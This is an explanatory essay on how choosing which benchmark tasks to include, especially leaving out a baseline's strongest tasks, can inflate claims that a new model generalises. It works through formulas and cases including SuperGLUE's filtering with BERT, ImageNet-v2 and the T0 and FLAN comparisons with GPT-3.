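# Leaving a strong baseline's best tasks out of a benchmark: how it inflates claims of generalisation, and how to detect it

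## How test sets are chosen, and what a claim of generalisation needs from them

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, with a fixed set of questions and a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Researchers use the word for both a single dataset and a large collection of datasets. A task is one unit with its own score, usually made up of many questions. A suite is a set of tasks that researchers report together, usually as an average or a count of wins. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the best-known suites, which has nine English language understanding tasks and a single average score.

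Developers compare a new model with a baseline, meaning an existing model or method, on a set of tasks. They may hold out some of the tasks, which means keeping them out of training so that a good score cannot come from practice on them. When the new model beats a strong baseline on tasks it was not built for, its developers say that it generalises.

Much of the evidence that models can handle tasks they weren't trained for comes from benchmark comparisons, which companies also cite in public announcements. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites one in which Microsoft said its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Whether a score supports such a claim depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose.

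### What "generalises" asserts

A claim that a model generalises is about a population of tasks, such as all the reading tasks that people might reasonably set. Nobody can run every task in the population, so a test suite is only a sample, and the model's result on it estimates how well the model would do on the whole population.

For any task *t*, let N(*t*) be the new model's score and B(*t*) the baseline's, so that the new model's lead is d(*t*) = N(*t*) − B(*t*). The claim is that the average of d(*t*) over the population of tasks is above zero, and the evidence is its average over the tasks in the suite. The suite average is a fair estimate of the population average if a task's chance of entering the suite is unrelated to its d(*t*). If tasks with a low d(*t*) are more likely to be left out, the estimate is too high, and adding more tasks chosen in the same way does not correct the error.

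The same reasoning applies to the questions within a task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a test score as an estimate of a model's expected error, meaning its average error on new cases from the same population. One condition for this is that the test data are independent of the models. Training on the test questions breaks that condition, and so does choosing the questions by looking at the models' scores.

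*New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the margin of error is wider when the questions are treated as a sample. The wider margin accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for a selection that favoured one model.

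Few benchmark makers choose questions at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least part of their questions, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The paper uses AIME, a school mathematics exam, to show how convenience sampling can mislead. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle because candidates can't use calculators, so a good AIME score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

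Raji and colleagues make a similar complaint about whole benchmark suites. They compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world and has a Carrot Room. If GLUE tested language understanding, they argue, its makers would have derived the tasks from a theory of what understanding involves. Instead, they find "samples of convenience", with little on negation or on how context shapes meaning. They accept that a suite can show a model generalising across the tasks it includes, but they object to inferring a general ability from that result.

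This seems right, but poor coverage is a different defect from favouring one model. A suite that covers language badly can still compare two models fairly, and even one that covers a field rather well is unfair if the tasks it omits happen to be ones where the baseline is strong.

The average score also depends on how tasks are weighted and chosen. SuperGLUE gives each task equal weight, for lack of a fair way to set the weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that, under its own method of combining scores, splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) objects more broadly that such an average changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks.

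### How tasks leave the candidate pool

The candidate pool is every task that could have gone into the suite. Two teams documented well how they narrowed theirs. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30, and chose eight tasks, including two from GLUE. (Raji and colleagues mistakenly attribute this process to GLUE.) Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tasks to see whether tests of the same ability give consistent results, and kept 48 of the tasks for the analysis.

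Benchmark designers exclude some candidate tasks early because of their language or subject matter. SuperGLUE is English only and excludes tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as understanding medical notes. Desai and colleagues left out material outside English or Latin characters, as well as three safety datasets with missing licences. Coverage can also be uneven within a task. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding about MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam across many subjects, that 84.9% of its questions on geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe.

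To save computing time, Desai and colleagues took only tasks with one prompt and one reply, and sampled 1,000 questions from any task with more than that. They still used about 1,050 hours on high-end H200 chips. Neither they nor the SuperGLUE team kept tasks that need human graders, which excluded some kinds of text generation from SuperGLUE.

A task's format can rule it out in advance, as when the SuperGLUE team preferred simple inputs and outputs, or it can cause problems that only appear in the results. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large evaluation, and found four tasks on which the three models included in both evaluations ranked in a different order. On one of these tasks, bAbI, the instructions demanded a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as the route "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all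 52. The score no longer measured ability, and the team dropped all four tasks.

Another reason for removal is leakage, when test material gets into a model's training data. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that 10% of the test pictures in CIFAR-100, an image test, had duplicates in the training set. Removing them lowered scores by as much as 14% in relative terms. Matching pictures or text can detect leakage directly, but it requires access to the training data. With closed models, as Gevers and colleagues explain, investigators often have to infer leakage from the model's behaviour, so they base removal on its outputs. NIST has tried to prevent leakage with a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, July 2026).

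Faulty labels raise a similar difficulty. A wrong answer key is a good reason to drop a question, but a checker who rereads only the questions a favoured model got wrong will find different errors from one who rereads every question.

Benchmark designers also choose tasks for headroom, the gap between current scores and the best possible score. The SuperGLUE team removed tasks that were too easy for their machine baselines. Desai and colleagues removed four tasks on which the top and median models scored nearly the same.

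Developers make the last selection after testing, when they decide which scores to announce. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed six companies' releases over the year to October 2026 and found 39 that gave at least one public coding result. Together these releases used 26 different benchmarks, so developers have many to choose from. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores for MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, the two benchmarks on which Indian models do best. Scores above 90 on MMLU are now common among leading models, which may be the whole explanation. But developers could also omit a score because of cost or marketing, and readers can't tell which reason applies from the missing score alone.

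A partial remedy is to trust only tests that several developers picked independently. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) takes the headline tables of five release reports and keeps the benchmarks that appear in at least two. This removes benchmarks that appear in only one report, but it cannot recover a test that every developer has stopped reporting.

### Features known in advance, and scores

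Some of these exclusions depend on features that anyone could check before running a model, such as the language, the licence, the length of the input, or whether a computer can mark the answers. The rest depend on the scores that models obtained, which is selection on the outcome.

Excluding tasks by feature can still bias a comparison, as when an English-only suite favours a model trained mostly on English. But the people who made the suite can disclose the restriction and limit their claim to English tasks with automatic marking, so readers can see that it doesn't cover Swahili. When tasks are selected on the outcome, an accurate description of the population is something like "tasks on which the baseline did poorly", and few people want to make a claim about that population.

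SuperGLUE shows both kinds at work, and its makers documented them with unusual candour. After applying their criteria on language, format and licence, they ran the remaining candidates past hired crowd workers and past BERT, the language model behind many of the best GLUE results at the time. BERT thus served as a reference model, one whose scores help decide what stays. These are four of the tasks that went:

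| Dropped task | What it asks | BERT | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | Do two sentences mean the same? | 91.9 | 84 |
| GAP | Which person does a pronoun refer to? | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Query Well-Formedness | Is a search query a proper question? | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| Ultrafine Entity Typing | Does a label fit a word or phrase? | 55.0 | 60.2 |

Wang and colleagues wrote that the gap between humans and BERT on Query Well-Formedness was "smaller than we were willing to tolerate". They then used BERT as the main baseline on the finished suite, where it averaged 69.0 against 89.8 for humans. A version with extra training reached 71.5. The human lead over BERT averages about 21 points on the eight tasks that stayed, compared with about 2 on the four that were dropped. The comparison is rough because both averages mix different metrics, but dropping tasks with small gaps would be expected to produce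 a difference in this direction.

The selection was legitimate, since the team wanted a suite with room for progress, said so, and listed what they had removed. But a reader would be wrong to take the 21 points as a measure of how far BERT trailed people at understanding English. Someone who showed a new model beating BERT on these eight tasks would also be wrong to call the margin typical, because the team had already removed several of the tasks BERT did best on.

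The two groups can be hard to tell apart. Most candidate tasks come with published results, so a person who picks tasks for being "challenging" may be selecting on scores without running anything. Desai and colleagues used scores to flag tasks in their format screen, but they then read the outputs and found faults, such as bAbI's one-word rule, that anyone can confirm without knowing which model they hurt.

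### When selecting on scores is reasonable

A test is no use for telling models apart if they all pass it or all fail it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that questions far below or far above the ability of current models contribute little to a comparison, so harder questions become more useful as models improve. The only practical way to find out how difficult a question is for current models is to run them on it.

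Benchmarks can need replacing quickly. By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE appeared, the best system scored 88.4 on it, against an estimated 87.1 for humans. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, was hard enough to be included in SuperGLUE that year, when the best BERT version scored 10 points below people. In 2026, Desai and colleagues discarded it and three other tasks as saturated. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) excludes results on three long-popular benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, from after frontier performance last improved, because later scores are limited by the benchmark's ceiling.

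It matters a great deal which models' scores are used to select tasks. Desai and colleagues took the gap between the best and median scores of their 53 models, divided it by the possible range of scores, and dropped a task if the result fell below 0.05. Under that rule, no single model's strengths determine which tasks are kept. SuperGLUE selected tasks using the scores of one family of models, which was also the baseline. Even a rule that favours no particular model affects the results, because removing tasks on which two models tie raises the average lead of whichever is ahead.

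The other good reason to select tasks is expense, and in this case we can check whether the selection distorted the results. *EvalBuilder* (2026) tests whether language models can build small benchmarks that stand in for larger ones. The builder may query only a "visible" group of models. The evaluators then collect fresh answers from those models and from a second group that the builder never saw. They count how often the small benchmark puts a pair of models in the same order as the full one, and report the two groups separately. Agreement on the visible group alone would be weak evidence, because the builder could have kept only the questions that reproduced the order it had already found.

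## How dropping the baseline's best tasks changes the result

The table below gives invented scores for a baseline and a new model on a candidate pool of ten tasks. Each score is the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly.

| Task | Baseline | New model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| 2 | 85 | 76 | −9 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| 4 | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| 5 | 65 | 68 | +3 |
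| 6 | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| 7 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| 8 | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| 9 | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| 10 | 40 | 46 | +6 |

On the full suite, the baseline averages 64.0 and the new model 64.8. The new model leads by 0.8 points and wins seven of the ten tasks. Without tasks 1, 2 and 3, where the baseline scored highest, the baseline's average falls to 55.0 and the new model's to 59.1. The lead grows to 4.1 points, and the new model wins all seven remaining tasks.

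Neither model has changed, and every score in the shorter table is accurate. A team could arrive at that table by following an ordinary rule about headroom, such as leaving out any task on which existing models score 80 or more. But someone who saw only the seven tasks would think the new model was better at every kind of task, and a simple significance test would seem to confirm it.

Averaged over all 120 ways to drop three of the ten tasks, the new model's lead is still 0.8 points. Dropping the baseline's three worst tasks puts the new model 1.4 points behind, though it still wins four of the remaining seven. Dropping the baseline's three best tasks gives the new model the largest lead of any of these choices, because those are the only tasks it lost. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues call the general dependence of results on the choice of tasks "task selection bias" in *The Benchmark Lottery*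 (2021).

### The general formula

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a few of their properties determine the size of the bias. Let *sb* be the spread (standard deviation) of the baseline's scores across the candidate pool, *sa* the spread of the new model's scores, and *r* the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose a team keeps only the tasks on which the baseline scores below some cut-off, and let *z* be the distance from the baseline's average to that cut-off, in units of *sb*.

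Cutting the top off a bell curve lowers its average. The baseline's average falls by *sb* × *L*, where

*L* = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*)

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *z*, which is also the share of tasks the team keeps. *L* is 0.35 when the team drops the top fifth of tasks and 0.80 when it drops the top half.

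The new model's average usually falls too, since a task that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the other. For each point the baseline scores above its average on a task, the new model can be expected to score *r* × *sa* / *sb* points above its own average. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* calculates this slope for an example about heights that goes back to the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. If parents' heights have a spread of 2 inches, children's heights have a spread of 2.8 inches, and the correlation is 0.5, the slope is 0.7. Parents who are 2 inches taller than average therefore have children who are, on average, 1.4 inches taller than average.

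So when the baseline's average falls by *sb* × *L*, the new model's falls by *r* × *sa* × *L*. The difference between the two falls is the amount that the selection adds to the new model's lead:

added lead = (*sb* − *r* × *sa*) × *L*

Suppose both spreads are 15 points and the correlation is 0.6. Dropping the fifth of tasks where the baseline scores highest lowers its average by about 5.3 points and the new model's by about 3.2, which adds 2.1 points to the new model's lead. The table gives the result for other cuts. Its last column gives the result when the team instead drops the tasks where the baseline is furthest ahead of the new model.

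| Share of tasks dropped | *L* | Points added when dropping by the baseline's score | Points added when dropping by the baseline's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Top fifth | 0.35 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Top three tenths | 0.50 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 4.8 | 10.7 |

Win counts also shift. If the two models are level over the whole pool, each wins half of the tasks. Removing the baseline's best fifth of tasks raises the new model's share of wins on the rest to about 56%, and removing the best half raises it to about 65%.

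The formula does not include the number of tasks, so a larger suite filtered in the same way has a narrower margin of error but the same bias.

When the two spreads are equal, the formula is the one statisticians use for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, tested it by simulation. Each run assigned 10,000 imaginary patients costs for two successive periods, with the same average and a spread of $1,350 in both, and separated out the fifth who cost most in the first period. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two periods' costs, the other four fifths cost $236 more on average in the second period, although nothing had happened to them. The formula gives the same figure to within a dollar.

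Real benchmark scores are not normally distributed, if only because they can't exceed 100, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on normality. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes the same problem in psychology, where researchers look for unconscious learning by selecting people who score at or below chance on an awareness test and checking whether they still perform well on the task. In a simulation of 200 people with a correlation of 0.28 between awareness and performance, the quarter with the lowest awareness scores averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on awareness, but only 0.34 below it on performance. Shanks points out that the argument depends on the correlation being imperfect, not on the shape of the distribution.

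The formula is less reliable for the size of the effect. When Linden applied it to the skewed health scores of 34 people who had received no treatment, it predicted a rise of 3.4 points, but the actual rise was 8.3. The figures in the table above are therefore rough estimates for a typical suite. Anyone who has the scores on the dropped tasks can compute both averages directly instead of using the formula.

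### When the bias disappears or reverses

The added lead is zero when *r* × *sa* equals *sb*. This requires either equal spreads and a perfect correlation, or a new model whose scores vary more from task to task than the baseline's do. For instance, with a correlation of 0.6, the added lead is zero if the baseline's spread is 12 and the new model's is 20.

If *r* × *sa* is larger than *sb*, dropping the baseline's best tasks shrinks the new model's lead. This happens when the new model has an exaggerated version of the baseline's profile, further ahead where the baseline is strong and further behind where it is weak. With a baseline spread of 10, a new-model spread of 20 and a correlation of 0.8, for example, dropping the baseline's best fifth of tasks cuts the lead by about 2.1 points.

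Even when the two models' scores are highly correlated, dropping the baseline's best tasks can increase the new model's lead if its scores vary less across tasks. In the ten-task table, the correlation is 0.98, but the spread of scores is 16.2 points for the baseline and 11.2 for the new model. The new model's average therefore falls by about 0.68 points for each point that the baseline's falls. Dropping three tasks lowered the baseline's average by 9 points, so we would expect the lead to grow by about 2.9 points. It grew by 3.3 because the scores don't lie exactly on a straight line.

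The same reasoning applies when a team drops the tasks on which a third, reference model does best. This adds (*rb* × *sb* − *rn* × *sa*) × *L* to the new model's lead, where *rb* is the reference model's correlation with the baseline and *rn* is its correlation with the new model. When the spreads are equal, using a reference model that correlates equally with both adds nothing. If both spreads are 15 and the reference model correlates at 0.9 with the baseline and 0.6 with the new model, dropping the reference model's best fifth of tasks adds about 1.6 points.

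This matters for suites like SuperGLUE, which used BERT's scores to choose tasks. A model similar to BERT would tend to lose its best tasks too, while a model with different strengths would keep more of its own. The suite could then favour the second model, even though the suite's makers had never seen either.

### Dropping tasks by the baseline's advantage

A team that has already tested its new model can drop the tasks on which the baseline beats it by the most. The bias then depends on the spread of the differences between the two models, which is

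√(*sa*² + *sb*² − 2 × *r* × *sa* × *sb*)

With spreads of 15 and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 13.4 points. Multiplying it by *L* gives an added lead of about 4.7 points when a fifth of the tasks are dropped, more than twice the 2.1 points from dropping the same number by the baseline's score alone.

Dropping tasks by the baseline's score has a smaller effect than dropping them by its advantage, because a high score is only a rough sign that the baseline is ahead. Some tasks are easy for both models, and removing those changes the comparison little. In this example the correlation between the baseline's score and its advantage is 0.45, so ranking by score adds 0.45 times 4.7, or 2.1. Ranking by advantage removes the tasks where the baseline is furthest ahead, so no other way of dropping a fifth of the tasks can add more. Its effect also never reverses, whatever the spreads.

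A designer can drop tasks by the baseline's score before the new model exists, and may have no stake in the outcome of later comparisons. Dropping tasks by the baseline's advantage over the new model requires both sets of results. A developer can come close to doing this unintentionally by looking for faulty tasks to discard only among the new model's worst results.

### Real differences and lucky scores

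The calculation so far treats each score as exact. But scores are partly luck, so the added lead has two sources. The composition effect comes from real differences in what the two models are good at. If the baseline really is better at tasks 1 to 3, leaving them out changes the mix of skills in the suite. The regression effect comes from mistaking lucky scores for real strength and unlucky ones for real weakness.

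The regression effect can produce a lead where there is no real difference. Suppose that two models would each get 70% on every task in the long run, but each task has only 100 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a score as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. Here the standard error is 4.6 points, so the baseline will score 75% on some tasks and 65% on others by chance alone.

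If a team now drops the fifth of tasks on which the baseline scored highest, it removes tasks where the baseline averaged about 76. The baseline averages about 68.4 on the rest. The team ignored the new model's scores when choosing what to drop, so that model's lucky and unlucky tasks still cancel out. Its average stays at 70, and it appears to lead by 1.6 points. (In the formula, *sb* is 4.6 and *r* is zero.) With 1,000 questions per task, the false lead would shrink to about half a point.

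Most real comparisons contain both effects. If the two models' measurement errors are unrelated, the added lead splits neatly:

added lead = *L* × (*C* + *E*) / *sb*

The composition effect comes from *C*, the variance of the baseline's true scores minus their covariance with the new model's true scores. The regression effect comes from *E*, the variance of the baseline's measurement error. In the earlier example, dropping the top fifth added 2.1 points. If each of the baseline's scores has a standard error of 4.6, the regression effect accounts for about half a point of that and the composition effect for the rest.

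When the units are whole tasks with hundreds of questions each, and the models have clearly different strengths, composition is likely to account for most of the change in the result. Noise matters more when a team filters single questions, because one answer is a very unreliable measure of whether a model can handle a question.

Evaluators can also reduce the false lead by averaging several measurements before they apply a cut-off, as Linden recommends. If the team in the example had ranked tasks by the baseline's average over four independent sets of 100 questions, the false lead would have halved to about 0.8 points. Averaging would not reduce the composition effect, because better measurement makes it easier to identify the tasks on which the baseline is truly strong.

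### What a fresh run of the baseline removes

A team can separate the two effects by fixing its list of kept tasks and then running the baseline on them again with new questions of the same kind. In the example of the equal models, the baseline now averages about 70 and the false lead disappears, because the luck that decided which tasks stayed does not repeat.

A fresh run does not remove the composition effect, because a baseline that is truly weak on the kept tasks will be weak on them again. If the scores in the ten-task table are accurate, a rerun would still put the new model 4.1 points ahead on the seven tasks. That lead is real for those seven, but extending it to all ten is a mistake that only the results on the missing three can correct.

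If the team dropped tasks according to how far the baseline beat the new model, it has to rerun both models. That rule keeps tasks where the baseline was unlucky or the new model was lucky. For the two equal models, it produces a false lead of about 2.3 points, half from the baseline's bad luck and half from the new model's good luck, so rerunning only the baseline would leave a false lead of more than a point.

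The fresh run also needs fresh questions. Miller divides the noise in a score into two parts, one from which questions ended up in the test and one from how the model happened to answer each question. Running the same questions again changes only the second part. In one of Miller's worked examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, and the second part makes up two thirds of the variance, so a rerun on the same questions would undo two thirds of the baseline's false dip. Some of the remainder may cancel out when the models are compared because, as Miller notes, even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

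Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured a very large number of model pairs and found that when two models answered the same questions, the noise in their answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. Someone who can only repeat the original test should therefore still be able to remove most of the regression effect. But this result is for models whose answers vary from run to run, and a model that always gives the same answer will reproduce its old score.

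Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, gives an example where repeating the test did not help. Schröder trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short computer programs print, and tested it on 889 programs that the untrained model had failed in all four of its attempts. On a later run, the untrained model still got only 12 right. After one round of training, four separately trained versions averaged about 115. But on a fresh exam whose programs were not selected using the untrained model's failures, the same round raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Schröder concludes that the first round's gain was largely due to how the original exam was put together.

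### ImageNet-v2, a measured case

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured how much selecting on a noisy quantity distorted a well-known test. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, to see whether progress on ImageNet carried over to new pictures. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, which was hard to explain.

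Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new pictures as clear as the old ones by matching the two test sets on selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agree that a picture shows what its label says. This mattered because models are more accurate on pictures with a high selection frequency. The team collected a large pool of candidate pictures from Flickr, had about ten annotators judge each one, and did the same for a sample of the originals. For each label, they then drew ten candidates with selection frequencies in the same proportions as the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they took four candidate goldfish pictures from that range.

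Ten annotators give only a rough measure of a picture's quality. Suppose eight of the ten accept a picture from the Flickr pool, and eight of the ten accept one from ImageNet. Many pictures in the Flickr pool are poor, so the Flickr picture is more likely to be a mediocre one that scored too high by chance. The ImageNet picture is more likely to be a good one that scored too low, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered out poor pictures. On average, the Flickr picture is therefore worse, even though the two have the same score.

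Engstrom and colleagues compare this to two piles of coins, one of coins rigged to always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. Their recorded flips are identical to those of the rigged coins, so studying the records can't reveal the difference, but flipping each coin ten more times would.

They also give a simple mathematical model of the process. In their illustrative version, matching on ten annotators produces a test set that is 71% what the designers intended and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 annotators, the unwanted share would fall to 9%, and it would reach zero only with an unlimited number.

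To measure the real effect, the new study showed every ImageNet-v2 picture and a sample of the originals to 40 new annotators per picture. The two sets were mixed in the same grids, so annotators couldn't tell which set a picture came from. In the 2019 measurements, the new set had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original, at 73% against 71%. In the new measurements it was lower, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Both figures were higher than in 2019, probably because the new study screened its annotators.

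Because the two studies differed in this way, the team also looked for the bias in the 2019 data alone. When they repeated the matching with five annotators per picture instead of ten, the gap in model accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was causing it. They also matched pictures using five of the annotators and checked the result against the others, and found that the five used for matching overestimated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

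They then estimated how models would have done on ImageNet-v2 if its pictures had truly matched the originals:

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| None (original comparison) | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Matching again on the 40 fresh readings | 5.7 |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| Statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

Matching on the 40 fresh readings still leaves some bias, because those readings are noisy too. The jackknife, a standard technique, estimates how far off a result is by leaving out one reading at a time and seeing how the result changes. The statistical model instead estimates the spread of true selection frequencies behind the noisy ones. By the model's estimate, selection on noisy readings explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

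The exact share is uncertain. The jackknife and the statistical model rest on different assumptions, and their estimates differ by a point. Engstrom and colleagues also left out some sources of noise, such as differences in how strict annotators are, and they suspect that including these would explain more of the drop. The rest could come from real differences between the two sets of pictures, or from models having adapted too closely to the original test.

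ImageNet-v2's makers selected pictures using human agreement, not model scores, but the regression effect works the same way as when a benchmark drops a baseline's best tasks. It can be large even when a careful team is trying to make a comparison fair. The 2019 team's averages looked reassuring because they came from the same readings the team had used to choose the pictures.

The correction also changed a conclusion about generalisation. In the original comparison, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.13 extra points on ImageNet-v2, which suggested that better models gained more on new pictures than on old ones. After the correction, the figure was 1.01 ± 0.09, so the extra gain may not exist.

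## Choosing whole datasets: the 2021 comparisons with GPT-3 and the "hard" suites

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported its scores on dozens of datasets in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Many scores are zero-shot, meaning the model saw an instruction or a question but no worked examples. One average in the paper covers 42 benchmarks, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*.

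In 2021 two teams used instruction tuning to try to get abilities similar to GPT-3's from smaller models. Each team took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further on dozens of existing datasets, rewritten as plain-language instructions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) presented T0, which has 11 billion parameters. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2022, first released in 2021) presented FLAN, which has 137 billion. Each team held out some types of task from training and compared its model with GPT-3 on them. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, and FLAN beat it on 20 of 25.

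GPT-3's scores on many other datasets are public too, so anyone can check how far these counts depend on which datasets the teams used.

### How T0's developers chose their 11 datasets

Sanh and colleagues collected datasets from earlier papers on training one model for many tasks. They excluded those that weren't in English or needed specialist knowledge, and sorted the remaining 62 into 12 task types. They then held out every dataset in four types:

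- natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another
- coreference resolution, which asks what a pronoun refers to
- word sense disambiguation, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences
- sentence completion, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text

The T0 paper held out NLI because most people can do it without training, and gave the same reason for holding out coreference and word senses. It also held out sentence completion because it might be too similar to NLI. To make the comparison with GPT-3 fair, it kept every dataset in GPT-3's evaluation out of T0's training.

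None of these criteria involves GPT-3's scores. But the argument from human intuition doesn't explain why question answering stayed in the training set, since people can also answer questions about a passage without special training. There was a practical case for keeping it there, though the evidence came later. *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal* found that training on a few key tasks, mostly question answering, worked better than training on all of them, and that removing those few substantially hurt performance. Holding out question answering might have removed much of what made the method work.

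Including NLI probably helped T0 more than any other choice of task. NLI accounts for five of the 11 datasets, because the three rounds of one test, ANLI, are counted separately. T0 beat GPT-3 on all five. GPT-3 was very weak on NLI, scoring about 35% on each round of ANLI, where guessing gets 33%. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on four of the six datasets outside NLI.

One of the four is a near-tie. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, T0 scored 90.8 and GPT-3 91.0, which must count as a match in the paper. InfoQ (2021) gave the overall result as 8 of 11. BigScience, the research project behind T0, wrote in the model card only that T0 outperforms GPT-3 "on many tasks", which is true but omits the number of tasks compared.

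### GPT-3's scores on the datasets they left out

The table compares nine of T0's 11 datasets with 14 others on which GPT-3 has a zero-shot score. Most of the scores come from Wei and colleagues, whose tables do not include T0's other two datasets, WSC and WiC. The LAMBADA and WebQuestions scores come from Brown and colleagues. The table leaves out translation, arithmetic, word puzzles and a few reading tests.

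| Place in the T0 comparison | GPT-3's zero-shot scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Included | COPA 91.0, StoryCloze 83.2, HellaSwag 78.9, Winogrande 70.2, RTE 63.5, CB 46.4, ANLI 35.4, 34.6 and 34.5 | 59.7 |
| Left out as question answering, which T0 trained on | ReCoRD 90.2, PIQA 81.0, MultiRC 72.9, ARC-easy 68.8, TriviaQA 64.3, BoolQ 60.5, SQuADv2 59.5, OpenBookQA 57.6, ARC-challenge 51.4, DROP 23.6, Natural Questions 14.6, WebQuestions 14.4 | 54.9 |
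| Left out for other reasons | Winograd 88.3, LAMBADA 76.2 | 82.3 |

As a group, the omitted datasets were not the ones on which GPT-3 was strongest. GPT-3 averaged slightly less on the omitted question-answering datasets than on the included ones, though the comparison is rough because guessing gets half the answers right on some of these tests and almost none on others. T0's developers also included four of the nine datasets where GPT-3 scored 70 or more. A team trying to avoid GPT-3's strengths would be unlikely to keep HellaSwag, where T0 scored 33.7, about 45 points below GPT-3. When the team removed the instructions from its HellaSwag prompts, T0's score rose to 57.9, still 21 points behind.

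Four of the omitted datasets deserve a closer look, because GPT-3 scored between 76 and 90 on them and each could arguably have counted as held out:

- **ReCoRD** asks the model to fill a gap in a passage. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that its questions amount to identifying a referent, which is coreference. They sorted datasets by format, however, and so classed it as question answering.
- **PIQA** asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday goal. T0's developers classed it as multiple-choice question answering, while FLAN's put it in the same group as COPA, HellaSwag and StoryCloze.
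- **Winograd** is a set of pronoun puzzles. The T0 comparison includes a different version of it, WSC, but the paper's list of datasets does not include this one and gives no reason. Perhaps the earlier papers that supplied the candidates didn't use it.
- **LAMBADA** asks for the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues grouped it with sentence completion.

Sorting datasets by format is defensible, since grouping them by skill also has problems. Sanh and colleagues point out that "commonsense" datasets range from innate knowledge to graduate-level theorems. But sorting by format affected which of GPT-3's best results entered the comparison.

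### LAMBADA, which the team tested and then dropped

LAMBADA is the only one of the four that T0's developers say they dropped after seeing T0's score. In an appendix, they report that T0 scored 18.7% on the standard version. Switching to GPT-3's fill-in-the-blank wording raised the score to 27.8%, and then using GPT-3's variant of the text raised it to 40.5%. A version of GPT-3 about the same size as T0 had scored 72.5%, and the full GPT-3 had scored 76.2%.

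They gave two main reasons for leaving out LAMBADA. It requires the model to produce a word, whereas the other completion datasets offer a choice of endings. The comparison with GPT-3 also looked unfair, because GPT-3 had trained on the book collection that LAMBADA's passages come from. GPT-3's developers estimated that 57% of LAMBADA's test examples appeared in its training data.

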